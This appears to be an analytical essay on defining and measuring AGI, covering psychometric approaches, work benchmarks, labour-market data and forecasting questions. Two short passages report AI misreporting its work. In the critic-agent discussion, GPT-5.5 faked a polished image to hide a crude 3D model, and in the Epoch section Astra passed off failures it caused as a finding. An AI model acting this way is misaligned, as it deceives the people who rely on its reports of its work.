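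*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half the weight to senses and movement, on the grounds that human thought depends heavily on having a body. A model that did perfectly on language, vision, reasoning and mathematics but could not control a body would score 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues give movement no weight because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". Both choices are defensible, and choosing one over the other can change a system's score by dozens of points.

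Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable. The choice of weights matters a good deal if a total of 100 is supposed to mean that AGI has been achieved, though it doesn't matter for many practical purposes, since someone hiring a translator can look at the language scores and ignore the rest.

### Whether AI has a general factor

Psychologists can summarise human intelligence in one number partly because human abilities are correlated. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. Psychologists call whatever the tests share the general factor, or *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to these correlations, not to how many things someone can do.

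Researchers can estimate the general factor, *g*, with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. With five unrelated tests, the best combination would capture about 20% of the variation. If the tests were perfectly correlated, it would capture 100%. For people, the figure is typically 40% to 60%. Psychologists still disagree about what *g* is. Some think it is a real capacity, such as efficient processing in the brain. Others think it only summarises many overlapping skills, as a stock-market index summarises share prices without causing them.

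Krakauer treated AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. His data covered 14 benchmarks and 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to models from late 2025, but companies had published only 42% of the possible scores. His main analysis therefore used the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component captured 90% of the variation in these scores, far more than it does in human test scores.

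Much of that comes from progress over time. In a primary school, taller children know more words because they tend to be older. Similarly, newer AI models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer corrected for this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysing how far each model's score was above or below that line. He also looked separately at models released within a few months of each other.

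| Models analysed | Number | Variation captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 90% |
| All, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

Even 77% is well above the human range, so in Spearman's sense AI models show general intelligence. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found 66%.

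The "fall" in Krakauer's title is the drop from 92% to 77%. He attributes it to companies moving away from a shared recipe of larger models and more data towards specialised designs, tools and longer reasoning. He acknowledges that seven models in each period is very few. Saturation may also explain part of the drop, because once most models score above 90% on school arithmetic, the small differences that remain are largely noise, which doesn't correlate with scores on other benchmarks. A further drop to 64%, on four benchmarks, is based on only four models, too few for any statistical test.

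Krakauer also subtracted the general factor and found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. He reads this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the subtraction almost guarantees negative correlations, because the general factor here is close to a plain average of the five scores, and a model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on at least one other. If the five tests vary equally, the remaining correlations must average −0.25. It is more informative that competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate science, as arithmetic does with programming.

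A general factor would be a poor test for AGI because it describes how models differ from each other. If a shop sold good and bad pocket calculators, the ones that were more reliable at addition would probably be more reliable at division too. Their scores would show a strong general factor, even though none of the calculators had general intelligence. Factor analysis also misses any weakness that all the models share. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 for storing new memories, and a test on which every model scores 0 cannot correlate with any other test, so the general factor would not reflect the most serious gap on the list of ten.

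### Whether human tests work on machines

The main objection to scoring AI this way is that a test designed for people may measure something else in a machine. Vocabulary is a good sign of general ability in a person, partly because people who reason well pick up more words from what they read. A language model has a large vocabulary because its developer trained it on a huge amount of text, so its vocabulary is a poor guide to how it would handle a new problem. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call what their 591 models had in common "achievement", since it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

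Intelligence tests also leave out much of what matters, because psychologists designed them to show differences between people. Asking healthy adults whether they remember yesterday's job interview would reveal little, since nearly all of them do, but a machine might fail only on questions like that. The usual testing conditions may also be unfair to machines. Krakauer compares testing a model without its tools to testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down.

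Hendrycks and colleagues have a fairly good reply. They use the psychological theory mainly as a checklist of what to cover, and they add tasks that an ordinary intelligence test wouldn't need, such as recalling what a user said the day before. A system asked for yesterday's grocery list either produces it or doesn't, however it works inside. They also advise testers to reword questions, which makes it harder to pass with memorised answers. The reply works well for tasks that people want done for their own sake, such as transcribing speech, but less well for a maze or a card-sorting game, which interests psychologists only as an indicator of other abilities in people.

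Hendrycks and colleagues can't rely on performance alone, because they don't accept every way of getting the right answer. They use the phrase "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a system uses one strength to hide a weakness, such as rereading a long record of past conversations because it cannot form memories. A customer may not care if the system finds an old grocery list that way, but they argue that such methods take a lot of computation and break down once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated information. A tester can check this by asking about a list from six months and a thousand conversations ago.

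Psychologists take *g* seriously as a measure of human intelligence largely because it predicts performance outside the testing room, including at school and at work. An AGI score would need the same kind of support, but published totals exist for only two models, so nobody can yet check whether a system that scores ten points higher does better work.

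## Whether current systems can do most human work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition avoids the difficulties of human intelligence tests by referring directly to work. Since autumn 2025 researchers have published several large tests of how well AI does paid work, and economists have begun to measure its effects on output and jobs. Whether the results satisfy the definition depends partly on how strictly one reads it.

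### Reading the definition

| Phrase | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Highly autonomous | Finishes a task from written instructions without help | Runs a job for months, works out what needs doing and notices when something is wrong |
| Outperform humans | Matches a typical worker but is faster or cheaper | Does better work than skilled professionals |
| Most | Over half of the tasks people do at a computer | Over half of all paid work, including cooking and plumbing |
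| Economically valuable | Work for which customers now buy advanced AI | All work that people pay for |

Most employers would choose a machine that translated contracts exactly as well as a professional for a hundredth of the price. But if "outperform" refers to quality, the machine would not have outperformed the professional.

A claim that AI can do "most" human work needs a unit, such as projects or dollars, as well as a threshold. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects, gives their median price as $200 and their total value as $143,991. An AI that completed only the cheaper half would have done 50% of the projects but earned at most $24,000, about a sixth of the money.

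People who design tests also disagree about which work to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise two broad benchmarks, GDPval and Agents' Last Exam, for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design and finance, and deliberately omits government and real estate. They point out that for many tasks, a top model is already not worth its price. Their approach is a sensible way to track the best models, but a system could excel in all 11 fields and still do only a small part of the economy's work, so the broader benchmarks are closer to what the charter describes.

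### Comparing finished work

GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI introduced in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the AI's version with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons, and in March 2026 it reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

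Two equally good professionals would each win half of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, so GPT-5.4's figure suggests that it at least matched the experts on this kind of task. This is the best evidence for a loose reading of the charter. There is no such figure for Astra, the model Greg Brockman had in mind.

Current systems look much less capable on the Remote Labor Index, which tests them on projects from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for single jobs. The projects include architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analysis, and the median one took a professional 11.5 hours. Three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

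| Date | Best system | Projects completed to that standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported the October launch, and the July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) takes the November figure from comparisons that Anthropic published with its new model. In the same comparisons, GPT-6 Astra, the model that Brockman thought might count as AGI, completed 20.8% of the projects unaided.

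GPT-5.2 completed 2.5% of the freelance projects, although it won or tied 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval. Much of the difference comes from the kind of work. A GDPval task usually requires a document or spreadsheet, while a freelance project may require a 3D model, images that match it and a floor plan with the same measurements. Early agents often submitted amateurish or incomplete work, and some produced a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

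Part of the rise to 15.8% came from better harnesses. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. By July, the testers gave Fable 5 a budget of $150, up to 24 hours, and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. They had also added a second agent to criticise its work. The gain is still real, since a business would also give a capable agent proper tools, but the models themselves improved by less than the difference between the two figures.

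The human level on this benchmark is also below 100%. The AI has to match work that a client had already accepted from a particular professional, and another good freelancer would not always manage that. An equally skilled freelancer might match or beat the original in somewhat more than half of the projects, so Fable 5.2's 41.3% may be closer to an ordinary professional's score than it looks. Having a second group of freelancers do the same projects would provide the missing human score.

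Even a score of 100% would not show that AI could do most work. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and the designers excluded work that required physical labour, direct contact with a client or a long wait to judge the result. Tutoring and customer service are therefore missing.

### Astra's scores at a computer

OpenAI published Astra's results on three tests of computer work that bear on the charter.

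| Benchmark | Type of work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Tasks in desktop software | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks from many fields | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Business processes that involve several programs | 18.1% | 41.4% |

The OSWorld figure includes partial credit and covers only tasks that work without an internet connection. An agent can earn credit for filling in most of a form, even though the person who needed it may have to start again. In simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, down from about 75 for Sol, which matters if "outperform" includes speed.

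AutomationBench tests agents on work in sales, finance, support and similar departments, using customer records, inboxes and calendars. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* explains that a program then compares the final state of the records with fixed criteria. An agent gets no credit for a persuasive report if the records are wrong. Astra more than doubled Sol's score, a far larger gain than on the other two tests, but still scored below 50%.

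OpenAI's tables compare Astra with other AI models, not office workers. They show that Astra is better than its predecessor at this work, but an employee might score 60% or 95% on the same tasks, and the charter's comparison with humans requires knowing that score.

### How long a task AI can finish

To measure a model's ability, METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the model the same tasks, and estimates how its success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR put the horizon of a leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

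Models' horizons have since grown far beyond 50 minutes. The success rate OpenAI reported for its agents in November implies a horizon of roughly two to four hours for research tasks. But a model fails half of the tasks that are as long as its horizon, so an employer can't safely hand over every task within it. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter.

The measure works best for programming. METR found in 2025 that models did much worse on "messier", less structured tasks, and that horizons could be many times longer for some kinds of work than for others. The Center for AI Safety could not calculate a meaningful horizon for the Remote Labor Index, because agents were no less successful on projects that took people longer. They could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed to transcribe music, which a skilled musician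 does quickly. A music publisher can therefore learn very little about its own work from a forecast that AI will soon handle month-long software projects.

### From tasks to a job

A system can win most comparisons on single tasks and still be unable to do the job they belong to. If a job has 20 steps, all of which have to be right, and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, then:

no checking: 0.95^20 ≈ 36% of jobs succeed

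checking that catches and fixes 80% of errors: 0.99^20 ≈ 82%

checking that catches and fixes 20% of errors: 0.96^20 ≈ 44%

Good checking more than doubles the share of jobs the system finishes. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at the next more likely. But real errors often share a cause. Suppose the system misreads the instructions in one job out of 20, gets every step of that job wrong, and makes no other mistakes. Each step is still right 95% of the time, but now 95% of the jobs succeed.

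The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own work. Results improved when a second agent, acting as a critic, opened the finished files and compared them with the client's instructions while the first agent made revisions. But a critic can have the same weaknesses as the agent it checks. The Center's automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its actual 3D model was crude, as anyone who opened it in the right program would have noticed.

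However, accumulated small errors can't explain most of the failures on the Remote Labor Index, because agents don't fail more often on longer projects. More likely, many projects include something agents can't do well even when the project is short, such as judging whether an animation looks professional, and doing the other steps carefully doesn't make up for it.

### Eleven tasks at Epoch AI

Epoch AI ran the most direct test by giving models its own employees' work. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

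*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the task requirements on average. Even so, Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models were better at programming and data analysis than at open-ended work, and the requirements they met may have been the easier ones.

A mostly correct piece of work can be useless, as one of Astra's mistakes shows. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A person who checked only the calculations and the prose could have missed this, because the error was in the design of the experiment.

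New human employees also hand in drafts that need correction, so failing on a single attempt doesn't put a model below human level. Whether it would learn from the corrections matters more, but Epoch's test didn't cover that. Hong found in November that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also did not meet the standard for an employee.

The gap between meeting some of a project's requirements and meeting all of them is even larger on a benchmark of longer projects. It gives models the emails, meeting transcripts and data files from projects that last several weeks. Claude Fable 5 met more of the requirements than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. No model met even half of the requirements on 31 of the 91 tasks. Fable 5 is several months old, and its successor's progress on freelance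 projects suggests that scores would be higher today.

Current systems probably meet the loosest reading of the charter's condition for well-specified documents that professionals produce at a computer. They do not meet it for whole projects, even within the limited range of remote work that these tests cover. They are further from meeting the strict reading, which includes physical work and jobs that last for months, and hardly any of this evidence concerns either.

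### What happened to programmers' output

The case that current systems can do most human work is strongest in programming. Latent Space, a publication for software developers, had early access to Astra, used it heavily on practical tasks and called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". If that is right, software firms should be producing much more.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that AI can greatly increase the output of people who use it, without an obvious collapse in quality. But developers can increase the number of changes partly by splitting their work into smaller ones, and useless code may never cause enough trouble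 for anyone to remove it. The study also can't show what the AI would have done by itself, because developers were still working with it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

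This doesn't have to mean that the extra code was bad. Suppose a release used to take 100 hours, 36 of them spent on coding. A 180% increase makes coding 2.8 times as fast, so those 36 hours become about 13. The other 64 hours stay the same, and the release now takes about 77 hours:

100 ÷ 77 ≈ 1.3, or 30% more releases in the same time

The remaining hours go to deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. AI may be unable to do those things well, or firms may not have let it try, and the figures fit both explanations. Downloads are weaker evidence of AI's ability because they also depend on how many new programs people want. If human programmers tripled the number of apps, people would probably not spend three times as long using them.

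### Jobs and productivity

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US (covered by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

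AI is unlikely to explain the whole change, because in April 2023 GPT-4 was a month old and few firms could have replaced anyone with it. The comparison also assumes that the earlier trend would have continued, but firms may have hired too many office workers during the pandemic.

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) isolates the effect of AI agents more carefully. It estimates each public company's exposure to agents from how its share price moves with how much work agents do each week, and compares this with 34.8 million job advertisements. After Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable version of its coding agent, companies with one standard deviation higher prior exposure had 4.73% lower growth in job advertisements over six months. The effect was concentrated in non-senior jobs. Use of AI in general had no significant effect once the study accounted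 for agents.

The result suggests that the ability to act without constant help affects hiring more than the ability to answer questions does. But it comes from comparing more exposed companies with less exposed ones, so it can't show the total effect on hiring across the economy. Managers may also have stopped hiring because they expected agents to do junior work, whether or not the agents could.

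Freelance work allows a closer comparison with the tests. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% in the work most exposed to language models. Education, experience and ratings became less useful for predicting who would get hired, and price became more useful, apparently because clients saw the freelancers as more interchangeable.

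Over that period the best agents could complete only a few per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The two sets of work differ, but the comparison suggests that AI can reduce demand for freelancers long before it can do their whole job. A client who can produce a passable draft with a chatbot may hire a freelancer only for an hour of editing, or not at all. A fall in demand is therefore poor evidence that a system has become "highly autonomous".

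Other freelance work has grown. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. Both companies have a commercial interest in that finding, though it does not conflict with falling demand for other work on Upwork.

US productivity data show no sign that AI is already doing most work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, near the bottom of its range for the past two years. If machines had taken over half of all paid work while people kept working the same hours, output per hour would have risen far more. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, but Axios attributed the upward revision partly to investment in AI, and building data centres adds to GDP whether or not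 the computers in them do people's jobs.

These figures measure how much work AI does, whereas the charter is about how much it could do. Slow adoption could keep productivity growth low even if AI is highly capable, but it can't explain the results at Epoch, where the models fell short despite having accounts, files and permission to do the work. Epoch did drop making basic charts from its test, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

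## What the dispute does to forecasts

A forecasting question about when AGI will arrive needs resolution criteria, the conditions for counting the question as answered. Because people disagree about what AGI is, the question's writer has to choose one definition, and forecasters who define AGI differently must still predict when that one will be met. Two questions that have run since 2020 on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, show how much the choice can matter.

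### Two questions from 2020

The easier question is when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. It opened in January 2020, and the site lists Anthony (2020) as its author. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* gives its four criteria in plain words. The stricter question, from August 2020, drops "weakly" and has its own four criteria.

| Question | What the system must do | Do current systems meet it? |
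|---|---|---|
| Weak | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Not shown |
| Weak | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas | Almost certainly |
| Weak | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the exam pages | Almost certainly |
| Weak | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Not shown |
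| Strict | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Not shown |
| Strict | Show general robotic ability, such as assembling a complicated model car from instructions | Not shown |
| Strict | Score highly on questions from many fields | Almost certainly |
| Strict | Score highly on programming problems of the kind used in job interviews | Almost certainly |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy. Models that prove open conjectures are unlikely to fail at this or at school mathematics.

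The Turing tests are harder. GPT-4.5 passed only Jones and Bergen's five-minute version. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) considers the Loebner Silver Prize the hardest of the four weak criteria because only it has an opponent, a judge trying to expose the machine. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a current model could learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, but that game requires well-timed jumps, while the ARC games wait for the player to move.

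A single system must also meet all four criteria, so a company can't combine a chatbot with a separate game-playing program. In April 2026 the weak question was still open, and the combined forecast of about 1,700 Metaculus forecasters was 11 April 2028. In late October 2025, the estimate for the stricter question was June 2033.

### Always two years away

In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 11 December 2026. Over the next sixteen months the median slipped by sixteen months, so the event was still two years away. Forecasters appear to have been losing confidence in AI during a period of very fast progress.

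They probably weren't. In December 2024 they put a quarter of the probability before September 2025 and half before December 2026. If we spread it evenly between those dates, about 37% lay before April 2026. By then nobody had announced such a system, so forecasters had to discard that 37% and find the date that splits the remaining 63% in half:

37% + (63% ÷ 2) ≈ 68%

In the December 2024 forecast, the 68% point fell around the start of 2029. If forecasters had since learned only that the question was still open, their predicted date should have moved to roughly that point. It moved only to April 2028, so if anything they had become more optimistic. The calculation is crude, partly because the group of forecasters changed, but it shows that a later date doesn't necessarily mean less confidence.

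The forecast for the stricter question moved further. The median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025, July 2032 by August and June 2033 by late October. The same calculation explains about half of that three-year move. The rest could come from doubts about AI in general, doubts about robots, or a closer reading of the criteria, and we can't tell which from the median alone.

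### Answered to the letter

A developer could meet the weak criteria without building anything most people would call general. A forum comment, *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would*, describes taking an existing language model, such as GPT-5, and training it further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The model would count as one system because the same weights handle all of these tasks, and it could explain its reasoning as the rules require. But it would have gained no wider ability, and the extra training might have made it worse at other things.

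The stricter question could also be settled early in another way. According to the copy of its rules on Manifold, a site where people bet on such questions, it can be settled by a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system can meet the criteria, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. A credible press release could therefore be enough. Greg Brockman's remarks about Astra would not be, because he didn't mention these criteria or any others.

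Conversely, a system might be able to do nearly every office job while the weak question stays open because nobody has tested it on the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. AI companies have little to gain from running that test or organising a formal Turing test, so the forecast is partly a guess about when somebody will do so. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one person bet on "no" because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the single-system rule, not because of how capable they thought AI was. Chen and colleagues could say that AGI is already here and predict 2028 on Metaculus without contradicting themselves.

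Even the strict version may not capture what people mean. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance that it was at 76%, but there were only seven of them, so the figure is nearly worthless. The question's author had a good reason for asking, though, because a rigid model that could never develop a new ability for itself might still pass. François Chollet makes the same objection to most tests of skill.

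### Every task, but not every job

Wording affects experts' answers too. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be possible, meaning unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

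| Survey | Even odds that machines could do every task | Even odds that machines could do every job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap between the survey's forecasts for tasks and for jobs is strange. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so if machines could do every task better than people, they could presumably do the surgeon's job too. The survey assigned questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from optimists answering one question and pessimists the other.

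Both of the survey's definitions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That requirement would explain the gap if the survey had included it. The mistake is easy to make, and some respondents may have made it too.

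Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they mention two differences that could have mattered. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before estimating when every job could be automated, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Having just thought of the hardest case, they may well have given later dates.

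The way the survey asked for a date also affected the answers. Some respondents gave the year by which they expected a 50% chance of machines doing every task, and their answers came to 17 years. Others gave the probability for fixed years, such as 20 years ahead, and their answers implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues pooled the two. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that producing a single curve also requires judgement about how to fit a distribution to each person's few numbers and how to combine the results. A headline date like 2047 therefore depends on several choices that newspaper readers don't see.

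Forecasts changed less when the question was narrower. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. Dates in the near future have less room to move, but it is still odd that the forecast for all tasks together moved so much when those for individual tasks hardly changed.

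AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers in another round in December 2024. The median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026. The review quoted above, from April 2026, still called the 2023 survey the most recent large one, so its readers got expert views that predated the first reasoning models.

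### What each current forecast is about

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. It asks them about a milestone that excludes physical work, while others use their own milestones.

| Who, and when they answered | What would have to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
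| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
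| The same institute's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |

Legg's figure, which he called provisional, comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Kanchwala reported Hassabis's figure. The panel's dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) and assume that the milestone comes this century. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Those forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

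Some of the spread in forecasts comes only from different definitions of AGI. Legg's milestone is easier to reach than Hassabis's, so the same person could believe both forecasts, with Minimal AGI arriving in 2027 and Hassabis's milestone a year or two later.

Differing definitions don't seem to explain the largest gap between the forecasts, which is about two decades. The AI Futures Project's second milestone is about as hard as the panel's, and perhaps harder, because an AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would presumably also beat very good professionals in nearly all office jobs. If the two groups differed only in their definitions, their dates should be close together.

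Differences in wording and timing narrow this gap a little. "Every" occupation is stricter than "virtually all" tasks, because one profession that is hard to automate would be enough to delay the date. The panel also answered before the mathematical results of the autumn and before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. That report led the AI Futures Project to move its forecast much earlier. Three months before, Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish author, had given only even odds of automated researchers before 2029. A panel that answered today might also choose earlier dates, but it would have to move them by twenty years to agree with the project.

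### Where the real disagreement lies

Much of the disagreement among forecasters concerns whether AI will speed up its own development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI could soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. Both groups answered the same question, so definitions are unlikely to explain much of the difference. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% when they imagined that AI had already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would reach that point, rather than what would happen afterward.

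Lifland and colleagues' latest dates depend heavily on METR's estimate. The group calculates that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, then extrapolates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in a straight line puts the arrival of automated researchers in about July to September 2027. Extending staff reports of how much faster AI makes them gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when limited to simulated futures that match METR's figure.

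That last result needs particular caution. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November, so keeping only the futures that match means relying on rare cases from a model that had just made a large error. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler methods don't have this weakness and still mostly give 2027, but they all assume that the recent surge will last.

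People who agree about future test scores can still disagree about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025 benchmark results about equally well. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades. He and Eli Lifland differ mainly on how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards it. More benchmark forecasts would do little to settle that disagreement. Lifland and Erdil would have to find an outcome they predict differently, such as how many accountants large firms will employ in 2028.

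### Forecasts that someone can check

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He could do this because most of them concerned narrow milestones with numbers attached.

| Milestone | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
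| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most about both benchmarks. Superforecasters and the public did worst overall, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when a company leader said something would happen in six months, a good guess would have been six to eighteen months.

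AI progressed in mathematics faster than almost everyone expected. Todd himself had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by December 2027. *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, which they later raised to 75%. But its revenue forecast was too low. It predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

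Todd blames part of his error on how he read benchmark scores. On the kind of curve these benchmarks follow, he says, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects the next step from 10% to end at 12% will guess far too low. In another survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was already too low by the end of 2024, when o3 scored 24%, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*.

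These results don't show that AGI forecasts were also too late. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agreed with them. He also scored only predictions he had made or followed, which are not a random sample.

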